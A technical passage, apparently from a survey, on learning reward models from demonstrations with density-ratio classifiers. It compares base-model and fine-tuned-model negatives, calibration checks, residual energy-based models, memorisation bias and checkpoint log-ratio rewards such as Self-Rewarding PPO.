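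Fine-tuning therefore helps a great deal, but a long enough response can undo the benefit. A fine-tuned model that is only 0.1 nats per token from the demonstrator is 100 nats away over 1,000 tokens.

The gap between the demonstrations and the base model is smaller for a classifier with few features, because the divergence between two distributions of features can never exceed the divergence between the texts. If the classifier's only feature is whether the answer to a single question is correct, the gap falls from 2.32 to 1.76 nats. The eight-feature classifiers of Wiliński and colleagues, for example, did not come close to complete separation. However, using few features also makes the estimated ratio cruder.

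### Intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues cross the chasm in small steps. They place intermediate distributions between the two originals, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and add up the logits. A developer with a base model and a fine-tuned model already has a chain with one intermediate distribution:

$$\log\frac{p_d}{p_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{p_d}{p_s} + \log\frac{p_s}{p_{\text{base}}}.$$

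The four responses give these values:

| Response | Demonstrations to fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model to base model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 3.11 | 3.40 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| C | -0.80 | 0.00 | -0.80 |
| D | -1.61 | -2.64 | -4.25 |

The reward from base-model negatives is the sum of two log ratios, one between the demonstrations and the fine-tuned model and one between the fine-tuned model and the base model. The fine-tuned model is closer to the demonstrations than to the base model, and its divergence to the base model is 1.67 nats. A developer who can run both models can compute the second log ratio exactly from their log probabilities, and needs a classifier only for the first. With 1,000 samples of each kind, this reduces the standard error at A from 0.22 to 0.04.

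Estimating both steps with classifiers wouldn't give this improvement. If each response has its own free score and both classifiers use the same fine-tuned samples, the number of times A appears in those samples cancels when the two estimates are added, which leaves exactly the direct estimate. So a chain helps only if one step is already known, or if the classifier's form lets it learn about rare responses from common ones.

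The classifier's form helped in Rhodes and colleagues' experiments. On the two Gaussians with very different widths, the chain of classifiers did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In another test, a single classifier was severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while the chain remained accurate up to 80 nats with 320-dimensional data.

They also fitted density models to MNIST. With Gaussian noise, a single classifier hardly improved on the noise distribution, but the chain of classifiers improved on it by about 0.66 bits per pixel, or roughly 360 nats per image. When the noise was a flexible neural density model already fitted to the data, the single classifier and the chain did about equally well. By analogy, a developer who uses a good fine-tuned model as the negative generator may not need a chain.

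### The weakness of chains

Each classifier in a chain learns from two neighbouring distributions, but the developer applies all the classifiers to the same response. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and saw no harm from it in their experiments. They suggested that sharing most of the network between the classifiers might help.

The later paper *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which Rhodes and Gutmann co-wrote, reports a less optimistic result. The experiment used a chain with three intermediate distributions between two narrow Gaussians centred at -1 and 1. Every classifier was accurate on its own training distributions, but neither the classifiers nor their sum was accurate on samples from the two original Gaussians.

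Their alternative is a single classifier that sorts samples from all the distributions. It outputs one score for each distribution, and the difference between two scores estimates the log ratio of those two distributions. This works wherever at least one of the distributions has nonzero probability, because every sample helps train every score. A developer could train one classifier to distinguish demonstrations, fine-tuned responses and base-model responses, and compute both ratio rewards from its scores.

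A further problem is that the reward scores responses from a policy that may resemble neither the demonstrations nor the negatives. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) points out, for ratio estimation in general, that such samples may be far from every distribution in the chain. Adding steps to the chain between the demonstrations and the base model doesn't help with a response that lies outside the whole chain.

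### Making more steps for text

Most recent methods for distant distributions use a continuous path. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, replace the chain with infinitely many intermediate distributions, learn how fast the log density changes along the path and add up the changes. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) improves the training objective and tests it on Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension, a gap of 8 nats per dimension. These methods are slow to use because computing each new ratio requires adding up the changes along the path. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates that sum in a single step.

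The papers make their intermediate samples by blending numerical vectors, which has no direct equivalent for strings of tokens. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues took some parts of each sample from one distribution and the rest from the other. This gave accurate estimates of gaps of about 35 nats on grids of characters. But joining halves of two unrelated answers would produce nonsense, and a classifier could detect the join.

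With a language model, a developer can do better by giving it the first part of a demonstration and letting it write the rest. If neighbouring distributions differ by 20 tokens of demonstration, the ratio between them depends only on the probabilities that the demonstrator and the model would each give those 20 tokens after the same beginning. A 200-token response with a gap of 100 nats then becomes ten steps that average 10 nats each. This follows from the formula for sequences, but Rhodes and colleagues did not test it on text. This method would still have the weakness of chains, because the classifiers would learn only from beginnings that the demonstrator wrote.

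Mixing demonstrations into the negatives doesn't work. With a half-and-half mixture of demonstrations and base-model responses, A's log ratio of 3.40 splits into 0.66 and 2.74, so most of the gap remains in one step. If a typical demonstration has a log ratio of 100, demonstrations would have to make up only about $10e^{-100}$ of the mixture for it to be just ten times likelier than the base model to produce that demonstration. With a share that small, no sample from the mixture would contain a demonstration in practice.

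Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski (2023), in *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants*, analyse data and noise distributions from an exponential family. They prove that the error of ordinary NCE grows at least exponentially with the squared distance between the two distributions' parameters. Using a path of geometric averages of the two densities, with enough steps, reduces this to at most quadratic growth in the distance. With a path of plain mixtures, the growth remains exponential. Choosing the mixture weights using the true normalising constant stops the error from growing with distance, and the error approaches $\pi^2/N$, where $N$ is the total number of samples. That constant is unknown in advance, so they propose estimating it first with a geometric path.

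These gains require samples from every intermediate distribution, so the total number of samples has to be divided among the steps. The theorems also require the number of samples to grow faster than the square of the number of steps. Researchers usually draw from the intermediate distributions with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow iterative procedure, and the theorems assume it produces perfect independent samples.

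The results also apply only to estimating the missing normalising constant, which cancels when rewards are used to compare responses to the same prompt. They therefore support using intermediate distributions for reward learning only by analogy.

### Signs of trouble

A developer can check for most of these problems. The simplest warning sign is accuracy close to 100% on examples held out of training. Even an ideal classifier can be that accurate, but if it makes almost no mistakes, the developer can't tell whether it is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A logit of 3 implies one mistake in about 21 cases, which is easy to check, but a logit of 10 implies one in about 22,000, so 2,000 held-out examples can't distinguish a true logit of 10 from one of 20.

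Another warning sign is that the logits keep growing as training continues. If the data determine the logits, their average on held-out demonstrations should level off, and moderate changes to the penalty on large weights should make little difference. The developer can also repeat the earlier check that the estimated ratio averages 1 over fresh negatives. When the distributions are far apart, this average will usually be near zero.

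*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for samples from each distribution. If the histograms don't overlap, the distributions themselves probably overlap little.

A developer can also estimate the gap between the demonstrations and the base model before training a classifier. For each held-out demonstration, the developer subtracts the base model's log probability from the fine-tuned model's, then averages the results. On average this estimate equals the divergence from the demonstrations to the base model minus the divergence from the demonstrations to the fine-tuned model, so it can't overstate the gap except through sampling error. In the four-response example it is 2.24 nats, just below the true 2.32.

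McAllester and Stratos show that estimates based on a model's average log probability avoid their $\ln N$ limit, so this measurement works even when the gap is very large. If the measured gap is well above the log of the number of negatives, a classifier that sees the full text can't be reliably calibrated against the base model.

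## The rewards from base-model and fine-tuned-model negatives

A classifier is usually easier to calibrate against the fine-tuned model, because that model's responses are closer to the demonstrations. The choice also changes what the reward measures, and would do so even if both classifiers were perfect. The identity behind the two-step chain shows how:

$$\log\frac{p_d}{p_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{p_d}{p_s} + \log\frac{p_s}{p_{\text{base}}}.$$

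The left-hand side is the reward from base-model negatives. It includes everything that makes a demonstration more likely than the base model's text, such as answering the question at all, using an assistant's format and tone, and getting the facts right. The first term on the right is the reward from fine-tuned-model negatives, which includes only what the model failed to learn in fine-tuning. The second term is what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a developer who switches from base-model to fine-tuned-model negatives removes it from the reward.

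Failing to learn includes overshooting. If the fine-tuned model uses bullet points more often than the demonstrator, the reward marks bullet points down.

Both rewards are legitimate. Sun and van der Schaar note in their 2025 survey that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't single out one reward and that different assumptions lead to different rewards. Here the developer makes the assumption by choosing the negative generator.

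### Style and correctness

In the four-response example, A and B are both correct but differ in style, while C is wrong. The lead of A over B therefore measures how much the reward values style, and the lead of B over C measures how much it values correctness. For any two responses,

$$r(y) - r(y') = \log\frac{p_d(y)}{p_d(y')} - \log\frac{p_n(y)}{p_n(y')}.$$

The demonstrations contribute a fixed 0.69 to the style gap and 1.20 to the correctness gap, and the negative generator determines the rest. The base model gives B a higher probability than A, which adds 1.39 to the style gap, and gives C a higher probability than B, which adds 0.92 to the correctness gap. The totals are the nearly equal 2.08 and 2.12 given earlier. With fine-tuned-model negatives, the gaps are 0.29 and 0.80, so correctness counts almost three times as much as style.

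The apparent advantage of fine-tuned-model negatives depends on what this particular model happened to learn. Suppose fine-tuning had instead produced a model that writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.15, 0.75, 0.08 and 0.02. This model is correct 90% of the time, like the demonstrator, but it mostly keeps its own style. The rewards are now 1.39, -0.92, 0.12 and -0.69. The wrong answer C scores 1.03 above the correct answer B, and even D, which doesn't answer the question, scores slightly above B. The classifier is still correct, because this model writes B far more often than the demonstrator does, so a B is good evidence that the model wrote the response.

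The opposite can happen too. A model with probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05 has learned the demonstrator's preference for A over B but still makes many mistakes. Its negatives give a reward that does not depend on style.

| Negative generator | Lead of A over B (style) | Lead of B over C (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.08 | 2.12 |
| Fine-tuned model in the example | 0.29 | 0.80 |
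| Fine-tuned model that learned correctness but not style | 2.30 | -1.03 |
| Fine-tuned model that learned style but not correctness | 0.00 | 1.76 |

Selecting responses by the rewards in the third row would be worse than choosing at random. A single random response from that model is correct 90% of the time. If the developer samples four and keeps the one with the highest reward, the chosen response is correct only 79% of the time, because a C or D gets a higher reward than a B and is chosen whenever there is no A. With the reward from base-model negatives, the chosen response would be correct whenever at least one of the four was, which is nearly always.

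So which negatives are safer depends on what the model didn't learn from fine-tuning. A developer can get a rough idea by hand-checking a few hundred of the fine-tuned model's responses against demonstrations for prompts it wasn't trained on. This would show whether the two differ in how often they are right or mainly in format and phrasing. If the error rates match, a reward learned from fine-tuned-model negatives will depend mostly on style.

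Restricting the classifier's features makes the reward less harmful. If the only feature is whether the answer is correct, negatives from the model in the third row give every response a reward of zero, because that model and the demonstrator are equally accurate. This reward is useless, but it doesn't score wrong answers above correct ones.

### A comparison on real models

Sun and van der Schaar compared these choices directly in their 2024 paper. They trained four reward models for each of two tasks:

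- **Base against demonstrations**, with the base model's responses as negatives.
- **Fine-tuned against demonstrations**, with the fine-tuned model's responses as negatives.
- **Base against fine-tuned**, where the fine-tuned model's responses replace the demonstrations as positives.
- **Human preferences**, trained on preference labels in the usual way.

They expected the third to work best and the second to be especially prone to failure because, as described earlier, a classifier may simply recognise who wrote a response. Fine-tuning narrows the difference in quality but leaves much of the difference in origin, so the remaining difference is mostly one of origin, as with the model that learned correctness but not style.

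The tasks came from Anthropic's dialogue data on harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for Harmless (its content filter blocked many of the 42,500 prompts) and 42,700 for Helpful. Sun and van der Schaar trained GPT-2 on Harmless and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on Helpful. To test a reward, they used it to pick the best of N responses from the fine-tuned model, then measured the quality of the chosen responses with a publicly available reward model. They also counted how often the chosen response beat the one the model gives without random sampling.

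On the Harmless task, the results were:

| Reward model | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base against fine-tuned | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Human preferences | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |
| Base against demonstrations | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuned against demonstrations | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |

For comparison, the fine-tuned model scored 1.79 without selection, and GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.70. Sun and van der Schaar report that base against fine-tuned also did best on the Helpful task.

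They then asked GPT-4 to judge the two more successful rewards. It saw each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 chose it both times. The table gives wins, ties and losses for the first-named option:

| Comparison | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Base against fine-tuned, versus no selection | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6% | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9% |
| Human preferences, versus no selection | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4% | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1% |
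| Base against fine-tuned, versus human preferences | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7% | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3% |

A reward learned without any preference labels beat the preference-trained one on Harmless and did slightly worse on Helpful. This is a good result for learning from demonstrations, although the judge was GPT-4 and the models had learned from GPT-4's answers. The judge table omits both rewards that used demonstrations as positives, so the evidence against them comes from the public reward models' scores.

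### Does the difference in origin explain the failure?

With demonstrations as the positives, using base-model or fine-tuned-model negatives made little difference in this experiment. The rewards from base-model negatives scored slightly higher at every N, but the margins of error overlap each time. The comparisons at different N also aren't independent, since they all test the same pair of approaches.

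More strikingly, both rewards got worse as N grew. If a reward were unrelated to quality, using it to pick the best of 50 responses would be the same as picking at random, so the average score would stay flat. These rewards must therefore have favoured responses that the public reward model rated lower.

The three classifiers trained without preference labels estimate the three terms of the identity at the start of this section, so the reward from base against demonstrations should be the sum of the other two. Selecting responses by the reward that compares fine-tuned GPT-2 with the base model raised the score, and selecting by the reward that compares GPT-4 with fine-tuned GPT-2 lowered it. The sum behaved almost exactly like the second of these. So among GPT-2's responses, the remaining difference between GPT-4 and fine-tuned GPT-2 must have varied much more than the difference that fine-tuning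 had made. This fits Sun and van der Schaar's explanation, as long as the classifiers were reasonably accurate.

But their own figures suggest another explanation for the Harmless task. Let $g$ be any measure of quality. Over responses from the fine-tuned model, its covariance with the density ratio is

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{p_s}\!\left(g,\ \frac{p_d}{p_s}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{p_s}[g],$$

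because weighting the fine-tuned model's responses by the ratio turns their average into the demonstrations' average. With the scores above, the right-hand side is 1.70 minus 1.79, which is negative. The fine-tuned model had already overtaken its demonstrator on this measure, possibly because GPT-4 had refused some of the test prompts. A perfect classifier would then, on balance, give higher ratios to responses that scored lower. Best-of-N uses the ranking and a covariance is only an average, so this doesn't prove that selection had to fail. It does mean that the failure on Harmless needn't come from verbs or formatting. The Helpful task is a fairer test, because there the demonstrator was still ahead.

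There are other possible causes. GPT-4's and GPT-2's responses differ so much that a classifier could separate them almost perfectly, which would leave its logits poorly determined. The evaluation capped responses at 48 tokens for Harmless and 128 for Helpful, the average lengths of the demonstrations. If the same cap applied to the negatives, many of them would be recognizable by their unfinished sentences.

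The same paper contains evidence that contrasting demonstrations with the base model isn't always harmful. It includes experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. On both tasks, DPO worked better with demonstrations as the better responses and the initial model's outputs as the worse ones than with human preference pairs. The failed base-against-demonstrations reward used the same kind of data, but it had to rank responses from a model that had already moved most of the way towards the demonstrations, whereas DPO moved the initial model towards them.

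Other results suggest the same. Wiliński and colleagues also used another model's demonstrations as positives to train their feature-based classifiers, and the classifiers' choices beat random ones somewhat more often than not. Zeng and colleagues' reward became better at identifying the preferred response after training on demonstrations and the policy's own samples. Xiao and colleagues' method can draw negatives from either the initial or the latest version of the policy. They report gains over supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and coding, where copying the demonstrator's phrasing wouldn't help much.

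Sun and van der Schaar also tested the self-play method SPIN, which contrasts demonstrations with the current model's responses and trains the model directly. Three rounds on Harmless gave scores of 1.75, 1.75 and 1.77, which did not improve on the fine-tuned model's 1.79. Scores did not collapse as they had under best-of-50 selection.

A difference in origin can dominate the reward, and probably does when a very weak model imitates a very strong one. The experiment can't show how common this is. It used only one model per task, so a difference between the tasks could come from the model or from the data. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the hardware limited the experiments to models of at most 2 billion parameters. If a developer's model is already close to the demonstrator, the difference in origin is smaller, but so is the difference in quality that the reward should learn, and the result depends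 on the balance between the two.

### Replacing the demonstrations with fine-tuned responses

The successful reward, which is trained to distinguish the fine-tuned model's samples from the base model's, estimates $\log(p_s/p_{\text{base}})$, which the two models' probabilities also give directly. It uses the demonstrations only through fine-tuning, so it can't capture anything in them that fine-tuning failed to learn.

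Sun and van der Schaar describe the difference in origin between the positives and negatives as low, because both come from versions of one model. This removes the demonstrator's quirks from the reward, except those the model can imitate. In the four-response example, A leads B by 1.79 for style and B leads C by 1.32 for correctness, so this reward weights style more heavily relative to correctness than either kind of demonstration-based reward does.

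If fine-tuning taught correctness but not style, the leads are -0.22 and 3.15, which is close to a pure correctness reward. If it taught style but not correctness, they are 2.08 and 0.36, and the reward is mostly about style. In each case the leads from this reward and from fine-tuned-model negatives add up to the base-model row of the earlier table, so the two rewards fail in opposite situations. Sun and van der Schaar's results are what we would expect if GPT-2 had learned harmlessness from GPT-4 but not its writing style.

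### Residual models of text

Researchers were training classifiers against well-fitted language models before anyone proposed doing it to get a reward for an assistant. Their aim was to repair the language model's distribution. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, defined a new model

$$P_\theta(y|x) = \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(y|x)\,\exp(-E_\theta(x,y))}{Z_\theta(x)},$$

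where $P_{\text{LM}}$ is a fixed language model and $E_\theta$, the energy, is a trainable score that is low for realistic text. They used $P_{\text{LM}}$ as the noise distribution. Its log probability then cancels inside the classifier and leaves $-E_\theta$ as the logit, so the negative energy is a ratio reward under another name. *Residual* means that the energy only has to learn what the language model got wrong. The language model had trained on the same collection of text that supplied the positives, so it corresponds to the fine-tuned model here.

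The task was to generate the next 40 tokens of a news article or work of fiction, given the previous 120. On news, the strongest version of the ordinary language model had a perplexity of 14.89. A larger ordinary model, with as many parameters as the language model and classifier together, reached 13.92. The combined model reached about 12.4, which is an estimate because $Z_\theta$ can't be computed exactly.

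In one test, human raters also compared continuations of 333 news passages. They favoured the combined model over its own language model for 56% to 59% of the passages when the classifier could read the whole passage in both directions. When the classifier read only left to right, the rate was 53%, which could be chance. Raters didn't favour a language model that was simply larger, despite its better perplexity.

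The classifier improved the output even though the positives and negatives differed greatly in origin, with human writing as positives and machine text as negatives. One reason may be that a good continuation of an article is almost by definition a typical one. Another may be how Deng and colleagues used the score. They drew 10,000 candidates from the language model and sampled one with probability proportional to $\exp(-E_\theta)$, whereas best-of-N would have taken the top-scoring candidate.

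This makes a big difference in the four-response example, where the reward from the fine-tuned model that had learned correctness but not style put C above B. Weighting that model's responses by $p_d/p_s$ turns its probabilities of 0.15, 0.75, 0.08 and 0.02 back into the demonstrator's 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. With enough candidates, choosing one at random with these weights gives a correct response 90% of the time. Picking the best of four with the same reward gives a correct response 79% of the time, because the reward corrects the model's probabilities accurately but ranks responses poorly.

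A residual model multiplies the ratio by the noise density again, so its target is $p_d$ whichever language model wrote the negatives, and researchers can choose the noise purely for accuracy. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives the same derivation. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies the idea to a model that writes text by gradually removing noise. It uses that model's own guesses as negatives and says that negatives have to be close to the data. Like the earlier results on good noise, this advice is about accuracy and not about which ratio makes the better reward, which limits what we can take from this literature.

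Deng and colleagues also explain why a weak language model is a bad source of negatives. The training objective treats the two classes symmetrically, so a classifier can succeed by learning what either demonstrations or negatives look like. Text from a weak model has a simpler structure, so the classifier learns to recognise its obvious faults. The classifier then mostly removes the worst samples and does little to separate good ones from very good ones. Base-model negatives carry this risk, since most of them in the four-response example don't answer the question.

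### Using the reward on a different model's responses

A reward often has to score responses from a model other than the one that generated the negatives. In *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) studied how this mismatch affects a classifier's accuracy. They trained language models on fiction, news and Wikipedia, then trained classifiers to tell the original text from the models' continuations of 20 or 40 tokens.

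A classifier could often detect text from even a well-fitted generator. One about as large as the generator was right 91.7% of the time on fiction and 88.4% on news. Scoring text by the generator's own log probability was right only 57.1% and 50.8% of the time, so the classifier had learned something that those probabilities didn't capture. Some of what it learned was probably a real fault in the generated text. Deng and colleagues found that their language model repeated phrases more than human writers do, and that the classifier's corrections slightly reduced the repetition.

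The Wikipedia experiment compared two generators, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The transformer was slightly better at predicting text, and its output was harder to detect.

| Negatives used in training | Accuracy against the convolutional network | Accuracy against the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Transformer | 86.5% | 87.9% |

A classifier trained on the stronger generator's text lost only 1.4 points of accuracy when tested on the weaker generator's text, while one trained on the weaker generator's text lost 11.7 points when tested on the stronger's. This favours fine-tuned-model negatives when the responses being scored come from a fine-tuned model or something better. However, the averages of the two rows are almost equal, so the harder negatives made accuracy more consistent but not higher overall.

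Changing the subject matter lowered accuracy more than changing the generator did. On Wikipedia text, a classifier trained on Wikipedia was 76.4% accurate, one trained on news was 65.5% accurate, and one trained on fiction was 59.1% accurate. Training on all three collections removed this loss of accuracy for all three.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a later and fuller version of this work, tested a classifier trained on those three collections on text generated by GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. When GPT-2 sampled only from its most likely tokens at each step, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 79% to 93%, depending on the size of the model. When GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution, accuracy fell to 55–66%. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on the matching collection did better, at 77–89%. Bakhtin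 and colleagues conclude that matching the subject matter of the training text matters more than matching the complexity of the generator.

For a reward, this suggests collecting negatives on the kinds of prompts the model will receive in use, with the same sampling settings. This evidence is indirect, because detecting machine text is easier than ranking two responses from the same model. A classifier that relies on a fault every response shares can stay accurate on a new generator, but it would not help to choose between responses.

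### When the fine-tuned model has memorised the demonstrations

Fine-tuned-model negatives have a bias that base-model negatives avoid. The developer usually uses one set of demonstrations both to fine-tune the model and as the classifier's positives. If the developer also samples the negatives on the same prompts, the model has already been trained on the demonstrator's answers to them, so its responses are more like the demonstrator's than they will be on new prompts.

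Suppose there are many prompts like the one in the four-response example, each with a single demonstration drawn from $p_d$. On a training prompt, the fine-tuned model repeats the demonstration with probability $m$, and otherwise answers as it would a new prompt. Across all the prompts, the negatives then follow a mixture of $p_d$ and $p_s$, and a classifier that has to generalise across prompts learns

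$$\log\frac{p_d}{m\,p_d + (1-m)\,p_s}.$$

With $m$ equal to one half, the rewards change as follows:

| Response | Reward without memorisation | Reward with half the demonstrations repeated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | -0.80 | -0.48 |
| D | -1.61 | -1.10 |

The reward understates everything the model did not learn in fine-tuning. In this case, the density ratio also cannot exceed 2, no matter how typical of the demonstrator a response is. If the model repeated every demonstration, the reward would be zero everywhere, even though the model would still give wrong answers to new prompts.

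In this simple version the ranking stays the same, because the model is equally likely to reproduce each demonstration. Real models probably memorise some kinds of response, such as short or formulaic ones, more readily than others. The classifier would then find little difference between demonstrations and negatives for the responses the model had memorised well, and large differences elsewhere, so the ranking could change too.

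This can happen in the usual set-up. In *Real or Fake?*, the same text trained the generator and supplied the classifier's positives, although Bakhtin and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test text. Accuracy was lowest on Wikipedia, by far the smallest collection. They attribute this to the classifier overfitting, and the later paper mentions both the small size and the variety of the text. Adding news to the classifier's training data raised accuracy on Wikipedia from 76.4% to 81.0%, which supports the idea that the classifier had too little data. But a generator that had memorised its training text could cause a similar shortfall, so the accuracy alone doesn't establish the cause.

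Sun and van der Schaar's algorithm also samples from the fine-tuned model on the prompts used for fine-tuning. They made only two passes over the demonstrations and trained a small number of added parameters, so extensive copying seems unlikely. Any copying would also affect their preferred reward, because some of the "fine-tuned" positives would then be demonstrations, and the difference in origin would return.

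The remedy is to fine-tune on only some of the demonstrations, sample negatives on the prompts from the rest, and pair those negatives with the demonstrations for the same prompts. Sampling negatives on new prompts while keeping the old demonstrations as positives isn't enough, because the classifier could then separate the classes by their prompts.

A developer with only 500 demonstrations may not want to split them, fine-tuning on 250 and training the classifier on the other 250. Instead, the developer can divide them into, say, five groups and fine-tune five copies of the model, each on four of the groups. Each copy then writes the negatives for the group it hasn't seen. The classifier can use all 500 demonstrations, and none of the negatives come from a model that trained on the matching answer. This requires five rounds of fine-tuning, and each copy is slightly weaker than a model trained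 on all 500.

Related prompts need to stay on the same side of a data split. Bakhtin and colleagues cut the fiction and Wikipedia collections into 160-token passages starting every 40 tokens, so neighbouring passages shared three quarters of their text. Splitting passages like these at random would put nearly identical text on both sides. Dialogue data can have the same problem when several prompts come from successive turns of one conversation.

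A developer can check whether any of this is necessary by comparing the fine-tuned model's average log probability per token on its training demonstrations with its average on held-out demonstrations. If the two are about equal, the model has memorised little and the original prompts are probably safe to reuse. If the training average is much higher, negatives sampled on those prompts will make the model look better than it is.

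## Rewards computed from two checkpoints without a classifier

A developer who has fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations already has an approximation to $p_d$, namely the fine-tuned model itself. Substituting $p_s$ for $p_d$ in the reward from base-model negatives gives

$$r(x,y) = \log p_s(y|x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y|x).$$

Sun and van der Schaar's most successful classifier estimated this quantity, but running the two models on a response gives it directly, without sampling negatives or training a classifier.

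### Gains and losses

For a long response the log ratio can easily reach 100 nats. No realistic number of negatives could confirm such a value, but subtracting two log probabilities gives it directly. The reward also splits into one term per token,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log\frac{p_s(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},$$

so a training algorithm can tell which words raised the score and which lowered it. A classifier that reads whole responses gives one number for all the words together.

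The drawback is that the numerator describes the fine-tuned model and not the demonstrator. As an estimate of $\log(p_d/p_{\text{base}})$, the reward has an error of $\log p_s - \log p_d$, so it inherits whatever the fine-tuned model gets wrong:

| Response | Ideal reward, base-model negatives | Reward from two checkpoints | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | 3.11 | -0.29 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
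| C | -0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| D | -4.25 | -2.64 | 1.61 |

The wrong answer C now gets a reward of zero instead of a penalty, because fine-tuning left its probability at 20%. C still ranks below B, but the gap between their rewards shrinks from 2.12 to 1.32. With the fine-tuned model from the previous section that learned style but not correctness, C's reward would be positive, at 0.56.

A classifier trained on 1,000 examples of each kind has a standard error of 0.12 at C, and more examples reduce it. Only better fine-tuning reduces the checkpoint reward's error of 0.80, because that error does not come from sampling.

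The subtraction is also unreliable for text that neither model is likely to write. If the fine-tuned model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the base model gives it one in a hundred million, the token's reward is 4.6 nats, more than that of any response in the table, even though neither model has learned much about such a token. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two models' log probabilities as a reward for single tokens, but weights it because the long tail of improbable tokens distorts the raw difference.

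Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, had the same problem when they trained one model on the log ratio between two checkpoints of another. Training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the model further in the direction of the reward than training on 2,000 tokens, but led to lower accuracy on competition mathematics (45.6% against 48.8%). They think the ratio becomes large but unreliable late in a long response, where the text no longer resembles what either checkpoint would write.

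### Self-Rewarding PPO

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tunes a base model on demonstrations, then continues training it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. During PPO, the model answers a set of prompts, and the checkpoint reward for each answer is the log ratio of its probabilities under the fine-tuned and base models.

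The demonstrations came from TULU-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 instruction examples. The prompts for the second stage came from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but the method ignores its preference labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on following instructions (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and open-ended chat (AlpacaEval). These are the results for Mistral-7B:

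| Training | Average of four benchmarks | GSM8K | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.81 | 37.30 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2 passes | 29.96 | 46.47 | 8.95 | 4.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 6 passes | 24.22 | 29.04 | 9.75 | 4.97 |
| SPIN | 28.29 | 42.99 | 5.81 | 4.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 | 46.93 | 12.47 | 13.23 |

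More fine-tuning on the same demonstrations made the model worse, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. About 60% of the gain over two passes of fine-tuning comes from AlpacaEval, where the raw win rate nearly tripled. The length-controlled rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose much less. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 GPT-4 demonstrations on UltraFeedback prompts to the fine-tuning data. The second stage then raised Mistral's raw win rate from 16.21% to 21.18% but lowered its length-controlled rate from 22.63% to 21.73%, and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Some of the improvement in chat therefore probably comes from longer answers.

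Llama-3-8B's results without the added demonstrations were mixed. Its IFEval accuracy, under the looser of two marking schemes, rose from 28.42 to 41.49, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.48 to 11.86. Its GPQA score was about the same when it answered directly, but fell from 25.67 to 18.30 when it reasoned step by step first. GPQA questions have four options, so the fine-tuned model's initial score of 25.67 was close to chance. A score well below 25 suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form, which is a different fault from losing scientific knowledge.

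Zhang and colleagues also report that the reward works less well when the base model is small, the demonstrations are poor, or the model has overfitted them. Each of these problems can make $p_s$ a bad substitute for $p_d$ on new prompts.

### Why longer responses score higher

Zhang and colleagues first tried using each token's own log ratio as its reward. Responses then kept getting longer, and their quality fell. Almost every token received a non-negative reward, and the token that ends the response received no special reward.

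The formula explains why. At any point in a response written by the fine-tuned model, the average reward for the next token is

$$\sum_v p_s(v|x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_s(v|x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v|x,y_{<t})},$$

which is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions and so can't be negative. Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, so at first every extra token is worth something on average. If the divergence is 0.1 nats per token, another 200 tokens add 20 nats.

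Adding up the token rewards and giving the total at the end of the response stopped the runaway growth. However, a given response gets the same total either way, and this version of PPO doesn't discount later rewards. The change affects how the algorithm divides credit among the tokens, but the reward still favours length, which fits the AlpacaEval results.

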